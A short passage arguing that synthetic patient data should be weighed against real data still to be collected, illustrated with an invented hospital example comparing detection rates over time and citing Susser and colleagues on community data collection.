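The relevant alternative to synthetic data also depends on how far ahead a hospital looks. In an invented example, a model trained on a hospital's 300 real patients finds 70% of cases, and adding synthetic patients raises this to 74%. Collecting records from another 3,000 real patients would raise it to 85% but take five years. Adding synthetic patients is the better choice today because the model finds four more cases in every hundred. But if the hospital then cancels the data collection, the model will miss 11 more cases in every hundred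 from the sixth year on than it would have with the additional real records.

Susser and colleagues worry that researchers might use synthetic patients instead of building the community relationships that would bring in real ones, particularly for groups whose data are expensive to collect. Comparing synthetic data with the available alternative is therefore fair only if the alternative includes real data that researchers could still collect, and if they measure the harms of both.
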